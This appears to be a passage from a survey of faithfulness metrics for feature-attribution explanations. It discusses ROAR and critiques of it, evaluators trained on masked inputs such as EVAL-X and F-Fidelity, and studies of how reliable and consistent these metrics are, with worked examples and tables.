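Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way, which is what retraining is for. If retraining fully achieved this, the choice of fill would stop mattering. Rong and colleagues' correlations between the ranking for the mean colour and the ranking for noisy linear imputation show how far it does:

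| Test | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, original network | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| MoRF, retrained networks | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| LeRF, original network | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LeRF, retrained networks | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Retraining reduces the effect of the choice of fill in every row, and nearly eliminates it for LeRF. For MoRF, the order ROAR uses, a substantial part of the ranking still depends on the fill.

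The remaining effect can change which method ranks first. Among the four versions of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, ROAR with the mean colour ranked the plain version first and the SmoothGrad version last. With noisy linear imputation and retraining, the SmoothGrad version ranked first and VarGrad last. The class could be predicted from the SmoothGrad version's masks almost 80% of the time, so the mean colour helped the retrained network more with this method than with the others. For the SmoothGrad version with the mean colour, the retrained network's accuracy was 74.94% after removal of the top 10% of pixels and 74.95% after removal of the top 50%. With noisy linear imputation, it was 69.72% and 67.52%.

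This casts doubt on one of Hooker and colleagues' conclusions, that SmoothGrad is no better than a single attribution and often worse. They reached it by filling removed pixels with the mean colour, which penalises methods whose masks reveal the class. Rong and colleagues did not repeat the ImageNet experiment, so the conclusion may still hold there.

### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, object to ROAR on different grounds. Researchers still use the test, and Song and colleagues cite a 2025 method for explaining vision transformers, by Hong and colleagues, among the work that relies on it. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Someone who transforms a signal without access to its source can't add information about the source. If a researcher blurs an attribution map without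 looking at the model or the image, the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original did. In symbols, with A the map, Ã the processed map, X the image, and Z the model together with the choice of attribution method,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Song and colleagues then use a small example to prove that processing can still improve the ROAR score. An input consists of two independent coin flips, and the label equals the first one. The attribution map ranks either the first or the second flip as more important, depending on the model. ROAR removes the top-ranked flip, so the label disappears half the time, and a retrained classifier can reach 75% accuracy. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first flip higher, ROAR always removes the label and accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better score. But the new map is the same for every model, so it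 contains no information about any of them.

The example works because the fixed map happens to point at the label. If the label were the second flip, the same processing would make the score worse. The proof therefore shows that ROAR can be fooled in this way, but not how often this happens.

Blurring can average out random errors in a noisy map, which might make its ranking of the pixels more accurate even though blurring adds no information. A metric that works properly could therefore give the map a better score after blurring.

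Song and colleagues' experiment with random removal is harder to explain away. They compared two controls on photographs of birds. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither depends on the model or on the content of the photograph. After retraining, accuracy was:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
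|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

When scattered pixels are removed, a network can reconstruct much of a bird from the pixels that remain. A large rectangle can remove both the bird and the surroundings that would have helped to fill it in, so a randomly placed rectangle looks like an excellent explanation compared with scattered pixels. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared removed whole objects, so their advantage over scattered random pixels may have come partly from the shape of the region they removed. Hooker and colleagues had no random control with a similar shape.

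Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps for CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and the bird photographs. They used either a Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest score in the 3 × 3 square around it. For each operation they made 81 comparisons, covering nine maps, three datasets and three removal fractions. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 of them and blurring in 76. The ROAD score improved in 76 with max-pooling and 78 with blurring, so hiding the mask doesn't remove the effect. These counts include improvements of any size, and some were small.

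They also measured each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a smooth map. Across the unprocessed maps, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. This correlation doesn't prove that smoothness causes the better scores, since smooth methods might also be more faithful, but together with the random rectangles it makes that explanation likely.

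Grad-CAM is the main exception to the effect of blurring because it computes its scores in a late layer of the network, at a much lower resolution than the image, so its maps are already smooth. The 2019 study of pruning reported Grad-CAM among the best methods on ROAR, which is consistent with ROAR favoring smooth maps. Song and colleagues suggest that researchers report total variation next to the ROAR score rather than abandon ROAR.

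### GOAR and the choice of coordinates

Removing features by pixel is a choice that affects ROAR's results. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, imagine a dataset with one point in each of two classes. If the points differ in ten pixels, a retrained classifier can tell them apart until ROAR has removed all ten. If the axes are rotated so that the whole difference lies along one of them, removing that axis is enough. The ROAR result changes even though the geometry of the data stays the same.

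Like deletion, ROAR ignores how much importance an attribution gives to each pixel. If the classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, an attribution of (1, 2, 0) describes the difference correctly and (2, 1, 0) does not. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed, so the two attributions get the same score.

GOAR subtracts the whole attribution vector from the image instead of removing pixels:

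1. Move the image against the direction of the attribution, by a chosen distance.
2. Add a little noise and let a diffusion model remove it, which brings the image back towards realistic ones.
3. Train a new classifier on the results.
4. Count the images that the classifier has misclassified at this distance or any shorter one.

The diffusion step prevents the new classifier from recognising the subtracted pattern, which is another kind of leakage. Without this step, every method did worse than a random vector. The cumulative count is necessary because an image that moves far enough becomes easy to classify again.

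Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed the model's gradient with increasing amounts of random noise. GOAR's scores worsened as the noise increased, while ROAR's and ROAD's stayed the same. Park and colleagues regard the unchanged scores as a failure of pixel removal, but the 64 features are equally important, so no ranking is better than any other and a test of rankings should score them all equally. Each feature alone also separates the classes with about 97% accuracy, so accuracy barely falls until almost every feature has been removed.

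Their other test used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares attributions with the known workings of simple models such as logistic regression. They correlated each metric's scores with how well each attribution's top features matched the model's true top features. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the correlation was 0.95 for GOAR, −0.63 for ROAR, and −0.52 for Eval-X, which replaces repeated retraining with one network trained on randomly masked inputs. A negative correlation means that the metric tended to score worse attributions higher.

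GOAR's success here is partly due to its own removal choice. Subtracting a vector of a given length from the input lowers a linear model's output most when the vector is parallel to the gradient. Subtracting attributions therefore favours the gradient, just as subtracting a fixed amount from each feature does in a deletion test. The logistic regression weights used as the correct attributions also point in the direction of the gradient. Park and colleagues found that the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best under GOAR on images and tabular data.

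They concede that removing pixels is acceptable when the purpose is to rank pixels, which covers most uses of attribution maps. The case for removing the original features is even stronger for a table of loan applications, because people ask about income and debt, and a rotated mixture of the two has no meaning for an applicant.

### Variation across retraining runs

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights differ slightly in accuracy, so ROAR's scores vary from run to run. Hooker and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.53 ± 0.13% after randomly removing 90% of ImageNet pixels. The largest variances were 1.32% on ImageNet and 1.52% on Food-101, both for SmoothGrad-Squared at 70% removal. These are small compared with the accuracy gap of more than 50 points between SmoothGrad-Squared and random removal at 90%.

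On Food-101, accuracy after removing 30% of the pixels and retraining was 83.50% for the gradient, 83.95% for integrated gradients and 84.00% for SmoothGrad. In Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the accuracy of retrained models for the smoothed version of integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 points over five runs. Differences of half a point or less are therefore too small to rank methods reliably with five networks each.

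The uncertainty was much larger for some of Madsen and colleagues' results on text. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the 95% confidence intervals extended only about one point on either side of the estimate. But on the artificial stories of bAbI-3, the interval for integrated gradients ran from −77% to −10%. For gradient times input on medical records about anaemia, it ran from −14% to 32%, which doesn't establish whether the method is better than random.

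These ranges include variation in the attributions themselves, because Recursive ROAR computes new attributions from each retrained model. For ROAR, Hooker and colleagues computed all the attributions for a dataset from a single saved network and repeated only the retraining. Their small variances show that a fixed set of attribution maps gets a stable score, but not whether maps from another network trained on the same photographs would have produced the same ranking of methods.

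## Evaluating models trained on randomly masked inputs

ROAR trains separate networks for each attribution method, on inputs whose masks can reveal the class. Several researchers have instead trained a single network on inputs with randomly chosen features missing and used it to evaluate every method. Random masks are unrelated to the class, so training on them does not teach the network to predict the class from a mask's shape.

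### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much blacked-out patches distort a classifier's predictions. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, either at random or in order of saliency. As more patches turned black, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the model's new predictions had little to do with the photograph. Predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, and also found it with other fill colours and other convolutional networks.

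Researchers can remove patches from a vision transformer's input without filling the gaps. The model turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its layers accept any number of tokens, so they can drop the tokens of the removed patches and run the network on the rest. As patches were removed this way, a small vision transformer kept its original predictions for much longer than the ResNet, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, because the transformer also did much better than the ResNet when both received blacked-out patches.

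The bias affects both attribution methods and the tests that compare them. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the top-ranked patches under two colours overlapped barely more than two random selections would. The transformer needs no fill colour, so its explanations can't vary in this way. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed, using four explanations for each network:

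- its own LIME explanation
- one from the same architecture trained from different starting weights
- one from the other architecture
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four explanations changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, the network's own explanation did best, followed by the one from its retrained counterpart.

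Jain and colleagues also trained both architectures with a random half of the patches missing. The test could then distinguish between the explanations on the ResNet, and the ResNet's own explanation ranked first. The transformer's results hardly changed, so Jain and colleagues conclude that it doesn't need retraining. However, dropping tokens works only for whole patches, and convolutional networks have no equivalent, so most work on convolutional networks relies on training with masked inputs.

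### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the answer

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector picks the important features of each input, and a predictor guesses the label from those features alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the pair can reach high accuracy without explaining anything, because the selector can classify the input and encode the answer in its choice of features. One such method, L2X, classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly while giving the predictor a single pixel per image. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits.

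ROAR may not detect this, because a network retrained on the selected pixels can learn the same code. EVAL-X avoids the problem by training an evaluator network on random masks. Each feature has a 50% chance of staying in the input, a mask value replaces the others, and the evaluator learns to predict the label. In symbols, it maximises

E[log q(y | x with only the features in r)]

where q is the evaluator's probability for the correct label y, and r is the random set of features that remain. Since r is independent of both the input and the label, the best possible evaluator gives the true probability of the label for every subset of features. To test an explanation, researchers run the evaluator on only the selected features.

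The results on handwritten digits were:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another method that trains both networks together | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X is about what guessing would achieve. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, and it has an advantage under EVAL-X because it trains its selector against a predictor that learns in the same way. On artificial data in which one feature determines which of the others set the label, REAL-X selected that feature every time. L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, because its predictor can infer the feature's value from which other features are selected.

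Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the same artificial data, which has 11 features and so 2,048 subsets. They trained a separate model for each subset and compared the resulting scores with EVAL-X's. EVAL-X's scores were slightly lower, and the paper reports the same trend among the four methods. On one of the three datasets, however, L2X and INVASE had close scores and swapped ranks.

That check doesn't extend to images. With 784 pixels, a random mask nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 of them, so the evaluator is almost never trained on an input with only one pixel left. L2X's one-pixel explanations are therefore out of distribution for it. No single pixel could identify a digit reliably, so the verdict on L2X is surely right, but EVAL-X's scores for very small explanations are less trustworthy than its theory suggests.

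EVAL-X also learns from the true labels, so it measures how well the selected features predict the label. The model being explained may use other features, as in the earlier example of a bank that records income in both dollars and euros. Jethani and colleagues' definitions allow the evaluator to approximate a trained model instead, which would bring the test closer to measuring faithfulness.

### The in-domain single deletion score

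Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, made the training images match the test images exactly. They divided each photograph into 16 patches and fine-tuned standard ImageNet classifiers for 30 epochs, with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. Their test also removes one patch at a time:

1. Remove each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
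2. Add up the attribution scores within each patch.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums.
4. Average the correlation over all the images.

A perfect score is 1. Of the 23 attribution methods compared, the best that works on an ordinary ResNet-50 was integrated gradients with a baseline of random values, which scored only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image and so provides its own attribution, scored 0.797. Its additive design suits the test well, since removing a patch mostly removes that patch's own terms from the sum.

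Fine-tuning changed the networks little. The ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, but its accuracy with the most damaging patch removed rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. The probability it gave the correct class differed from the original ResNet-50's by 0.049 on average, while the probability given by VGG-16, a different architecture, differed by 0.133.

The ranking also changed little with the fill or the number of patches. Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random values and with a heavily blurred image as the fill, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking for zero. Dividing the image into 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave rankings that had correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the ranking for 16. ROAR's rankings depended much more on the fill.

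Training on masked images probably explains only part of the result. The same test on the network before fine-tuning gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking after fine-tuning. The patches are also large, and Jain and colleagues found that missingness bias is weaker for very large patches.

The choice of test still determines which explanation is best. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would score exactly 1 because it makes the same measurement as the test. Hesse and colleagues did not include it among the 23. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model and that no single degree of simplification is correct, so they consider testing one patch at a time reasonable.

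### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with up to 10% of their elements (pixels, words or time steps) missing at random, and cap removal in the test at the same 10%. The test has two parts, one for the elements that an explanation ranks highest and one for all the others. In each part it removes a random half of the group, or fewer if half would exceed the cap, and averages the loss of accuracy over 50 random draws. The share of the top s elements that it removes is therefore

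min(0.5, 0.1 × input size / s)

For example, if an explanation marks 100 pixels in a 1,000-pixel image, each draw removes 50 of them. If it marks 400, each draw removes only 100 because of the cap.

To check the metric, they took an explanation they considered good and replaced increasing amounts of it with noise, which gave six versions in a known order of quality. The table shows how each test's ranking correlates with this order when the test removes the most important elements. The sign is set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse.

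| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal, original network | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, original network | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best, but random partial removal without fine-tuning did equally well in two of the three columns. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing less of the input. The check also assumes that the starting explanation is good, and it shows only that a metric detects added noise, not that it would correctly rank two different methods.

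Zheng and colleagues also prove that, if an explanation ranks the elements correctly, the score can be used to find how many of them matter most. The score doesn't fall as the explanation grows to that number, then falls once the explanation includes less important elements. But with their default settings, the theorem guarantees the fall only once the explanation exceeds 20% of the input. If 50 pixels out of 1,000 matter most, the score could peak anywhere between 50 and 200 pixels.

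The benefit of fine-tuning depends on how badly the original model handles missing elements:

| Model | Elements removed at random | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 73.23% | 73.10% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 41.81% | 72.97% |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | None | 82.45% | 82.68% |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 10% | 79.82% | 79.24% |

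On text, removal without fine-tuning already ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how much random removal degrades a model's performance, and using a simpler metric if the drop is small.

### Language models built for masking

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) mask random words while fine-tuning a language model for its task, so masked text is normal input for the finished model. Researchers can then test attributions by masking the top-ranked words and measuring how much performance drops, without training another model.

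The evaluation covered 16 datasets and nine attribution methods, and used statistical tests to check that masked texts were not out-of-distribution inputs. Methods that mask words to compute their scores were consistently more faithful by this measure. These methods may have become more accurate because masking no longer produces out-of-distribution inputs. But they also remove words in the same way as the test, which could explain their higher scores, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

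### Whether the test still concerns the deployed model

A network can learn to rely on different features when some are often missing. Suppose the bank rescales its dollar and euro columns so that both contain the same number z, which averages zero, and its linear model uses only the dollar column, with weights (1, 0). The bank then retrains the model to predict z with each column set to zero half of the time. The expected squared error is proportional to

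(1 − (w₁ + w₂)/2)² + (w₁² + w₂²)/4

and the weights that minimise it are (2/3, 2/3). The new model relies equally on both columns, because either may be missing. An explanation that gives dollars all the credit is faithful to the original model but not to the new one.

If the bank accepts everyone who scores above zero, both models make the same decision on every complete application. Accuracy and agreement on intact inputs therefore can't show that the model reasons the same way as before. Comparing attributions is more informative. Hesse and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps of their original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 differed by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.193 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

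The tests differ in which network they explain. Hesse and colleagues compute attributions from the same fine-tuned network that they test, so the scores are valid for anyone who deploys that network. Tests of masked language models do the same. F-Fidelity uses a fine-tuned copy to test explanations of the original classifier, and Zheng and colleagues found that masking more elements in training makes the copy agree less with the original. Their vision transformer for CIFAR-100 also lost more than 3 points of accuracy on intact images.

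### Agreement between the tests

Each test requires a choice of how much to hide and what to put in its place:

| Test | Missing in training | Missing in the test | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X | Each feature, with probability 1/2 | Everything the explanation did not select | A mask value |
| In-domain single deletion | One patch of 16, in half of the images | One patch of 16 | Zero |
| F-Fidelity | Up to 10% of the elements | Half of a group, up to 10% of the input | Zero |

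The three tests' rankings of methods are hard to compare. In their noise experiments, Zheng and colleagues ranked damaged versions of one explanation rather than different methods, and Hesse and colleagues compared their score with other deletion tests.

Those comparisons agree only in part. Grad-CAM and similar methods did best in the two deletion tests that run the original network on altered photographs, while integrated gradients did best after fine-tuning. Taking the absolute values of attributions always improved their pixel-flipping scores but lowered the scores of the better methods in the fine-tuned test. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters more when the altered image is close to the original. When they recomputed the attributions after each deletion, the signed versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients scored best in pixel flipping too.

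In Park and colleagues' test on credit data, EVAL-X did nearly as badly as ROAR, and they argue that EVAL-X shares ROAR's dependence on pixel coordinates. Another likely reason is that the test's correct attributions were scores per unit, whereas hiding a feature measures its whole contribution.

Training on randomly masked inputs makes a classifier's output on each altered photograph meaningful, but even with perfect training, the patch ranked first can depend on whether a test removes one patch or keeps one. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 10 for "dog" if it detects at least one of two dogs, and adds 1 if it detects a lead. Removing either dog alone changes nothing, but removing the lead lowers the logit by 1, so the single deletion score ranks the lead first. If an explanation may keep only one patch, as in EVAL-X, either dog is a much better choice because it gives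 a logit of 10, while the lead gives 1.

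## Whether the metrics agree with themselves and with each other

Two faithfulness metrics that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. It is more worrying if a metric gives inconsistent results when measuring the same thing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used tools from psychological testing to look for such inconsistencies.

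Psychologists call a test reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures the intended property. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too many is reliable but not valid. A valid test has to be reliable, so inconsistent results count against a metric, but consistent results don't show that it measures faithfulness. Testing validity requires correct attribution maps. Tomsett and colleagues tried to produce some from images generated by rules, but this worked only with very simple models and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones, so they studied reliability instead.

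In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests. Each attribution method is a test, the metric marks it, and each image is a rater who administers the whole set. This gives three kinds of reliability that they could measure:

- **Inter-rater reliability:** whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on different images.
- **Inter-method reliability:** whether the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image.
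- **Internal consistency:** whether different metrics give similar scores to the maps of one attribution method.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Tomsett and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, 0 means the rankings are random, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

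Suppose a metric ranks three attribution methods on three images:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For ranks without ties, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ranks. Method A's three ranks (1, 1, 2) differ by 0, 1 and 1, so its average squared difference is 2/3. The average is 2 for method B and 2/3 for method C, and the mean over the three methods is Dₒ = 1.11. The average over all pairs of the nine ranks in the table is Dₑ = 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.11/1.5 = 0.26, which is low even though method A has the best average rank and method C the worst.

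With many images and no ties, alpha equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. An alpha of 0.26 would then mean that the ranking on one image only weakly predicts the ranking on another.

### Four attribution methods and an edge detector

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods:

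- saliency, using the size of the gradient without its sign
- gradient times input
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers and gives only positive scores

They added a Sobel edge detector, which ignores the network, as a control.

They scored the maps for all 10,000 test images with AOPC, in both MoRF and LeRF order, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. Their other metric removes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with that pixel's attribution. To save compute, they used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels for every image. They removed pixels by replacing them with either the dataset mean or random colours.

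These are the alphas for the rankings:

| Metric | Mean fill, edge detector included | Random fill, edge detector included | Mean fill, edge detector excluded | Random fill, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
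| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and every metric scored well below that threshold. The highest alpha, 0.48, was partly due to MoRF consistently ranking the edge detector near the bottom. Without the edge detector, the alpha for the same test fell to 0.37.

The average scores over all the images also depended on the test. In MoRF order, gradient times input came first with the mean fill, and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. In LeRF order, both fills gave the same ranking, which was the opposite of the MoRF one. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient times input came last.

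### Why an edge detector did well

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, so a LeRF test removes those areas first. Replacing them with the mean colour destroys little information that distinguishes the classes, so the output hardly falls and the map scores well. A MoRF test removes the edges first, but replacing every pixel along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast and leaves its shape visible. The output again falls little, which lowers the map's score in this test. Random colours break up the edge, and using them as the fill improved the MoRF scores of the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition.

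Their other reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the LeRF test removes those pixels first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network already gave its prediction more than 99% probability on 59% of the test images, which left almost no room for a rise. For these two methods, LeRF did worse than a random order over the whole test set but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80% or less.

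The scores also depended on the class. Maps of frogs generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than maps of other classes. Tomsett and colleagues did not explain why, and they warn that they studied one model on one task. Their results show that these metrics can be unreliable, and they advise researchers to run the same checks on their own data and models.

### Correlations across images

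To measure internal consistency, Tomsett and colleagues took the maps from one attribution method and correlated the scores that two metrics gave them across all the images. AOPC is after 100 pixels, with the mean fill unless the table gives another:

| Pair of metrics | Saliency | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF with random fill and MoRF with mean fill | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
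| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |

Changing the fill lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.77, even when the same pixels were removed in the same order. The single-pixel metric was only weakly related to AOPC, so the two evidently measure different things.

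A good map has a high AOPC in MoRF order and a low one in LeRF order, but Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing either score. If they used the raw scores, the 0.77 correlation for DeepSHAP means that images with good MoRF scores tended to have bad LeRF scores. The image is a likely cause, because an easily disturbed prediction loses confidence whichever pixels the test changes. The inter-method results fit this explanation. With the edge detector excluded, the MoRF scores of different attribution methods had average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67 across images, which means that much of a map's score depended on the image rather than the method.

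A correlation across images can therefore be high even when two metrics rank the methods in opposite orders. Take two attribution methods and three photographs with these deletion scores, where lower is better:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, black fill | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Method B, black fill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Method A, blurred fill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
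| Method B, blurred fill | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For each method, the scores under the two fills have a correlation of 1 across photographs. But on every photograph, method A scores better than method B under the black fill and worse under the blurred fill.

Two later studies reached a more reassuring conclusion about fills. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. On ImageNet, versions of the same metric with different fills correlated at 0.54 to 0.92, and they concluded that the versions give largely redundant information. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested eight methods on ImageNet photographs, varying the fill and whether the test removed single pixels or squares of 9 × 9 pixels. Versions of insertion correlated at 0.78 to 0.95,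 and versions of deletion at 0.87 to 0.97.

Both studies correlated scores across images, so their results are compatible with Picard and colleagues' finding that the deletion metric's ranking of methods on ImageNet changes with the baseline.

The same problem affects comparisons between different metrics. Vandersmissen and Oramas reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant better, and found correlations of −0.64 to −0.72 between insertion and deletion on a ResNet-50. They conclude that the two metrics define a good explanation in opposite ways. But some of the negative correlation probably arises because a photograph that the network recognises easily keeps a high probability in both tests, which improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score whatever the map shows.

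Their average scores are better evidence of a conflict because they compare methods directly. Methods with coarse maps, such as RISE and Grad-CAM, did better on insertion, and most methods with sparse, scattered maps did better on deletion. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the sparse maps of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the insertion scores improved clearly and the deletion scores got slightly worse. Blurring moved SmoothGrad from last of the eight methods (0.447) to third (0.185) on ROAD, where lower is better.

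Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most metrics, including infidelity and several that Tomsett and colleagues had not tested. The MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric were an exception. Their correlations were strongly negative, and Gevaert and colleagues concluded that researchers need only one of the two. But a good map scores low on their MoRF deletion and high on their LeRF deletion, and they don't say whether they reversed one of the scores before computing the correlations. The negative sign could therefore mean that the two tests agree about the maps or contradict each other.

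### Tables of data

A table has no edges or neighbouring pixels, so the effects that misled the CIFAR-10 tests can't occur there. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, still found little agreement. They used one artificial and four public datasets, each with a logistic regression model and a three-layer neural network. They combined DeepSHAP, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients with four baselines each, added random explanations, and ranked the results with three metrics:

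- **Prediction gap on important features (PGI)** perturbs the top k features and measures the average change in the output.
- **Ablation** perturbs features in order of importance and measures how fast the model's performance falls.
- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of one method's set of explanations with those of the other methods, without perturbing anything.

Barr and colleagues correlated the rankings of the explanations themselves, which the image studies did not do. They found little consensus between the metrics on either type of model with any of the three correlation measures they used.

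PGI's rankings also changed with the number of features perturbed, k, and with the method of perturbing them. On a dataset of spam emails, with integrated gradients as the attribution method, baselines from the opposite class scored best for k up to 11, a sample of the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger k. These results came from adding Gaussian noise to the features. The ranking changed when Barr and colleagues instead drew replacement values from the data. At the value of k they examined, the Gaussian version ranked the random explanations above those with the median baseline.

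They also took the correct explanations of a logistic regression model and shuffled a growing share of them between rows. Ablation scores worsened steadily, the bottleneck distance barely changed until half of the rows were wrong, and PGI did not track the errors consistently. PGI's inconsistency probably comes partly from a mismatch in units, as with infidelity. The correct explanations here are contributions, but noise of a fixed size favours scores that give the effect per unit of change in a feature.

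Barr and colleagues point out a different weakness of the bottleneck distance. The winner is the explanation most similar to all the others, so if most candidates are poor, a poor one will probably win.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which is occlusion for tables, on 32 datasets. One of their metrics was the single-feature correlation that Tomsett and colleagues had used. The other was Selectivity, a version of the deletion test. They grouped the results by how well the models performed. The largest group gave these average scores on cases that all three of their models classified correctly:

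| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature correlation (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |

The methods' scores differ widely on the single-feature correlation but barely differ on Selectivity, where LIME ranks slightly ahead of Kernel SHAP. Pereira and colleagues attribute feature ablation's high correlations, often between 0.98 and 1.00, to the perturbation logic it shares with the correlation metric. They also used only five cases per class from each dataset, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

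### Running the same test again

Psychologists also measure test-retest reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Tomsett and colleagues left it out because their attribution methods and network were deterministic. But their metrics could still vary between runs, because the replacement colours and the 100 pixels used for the single-pixel metric were chosen at random.

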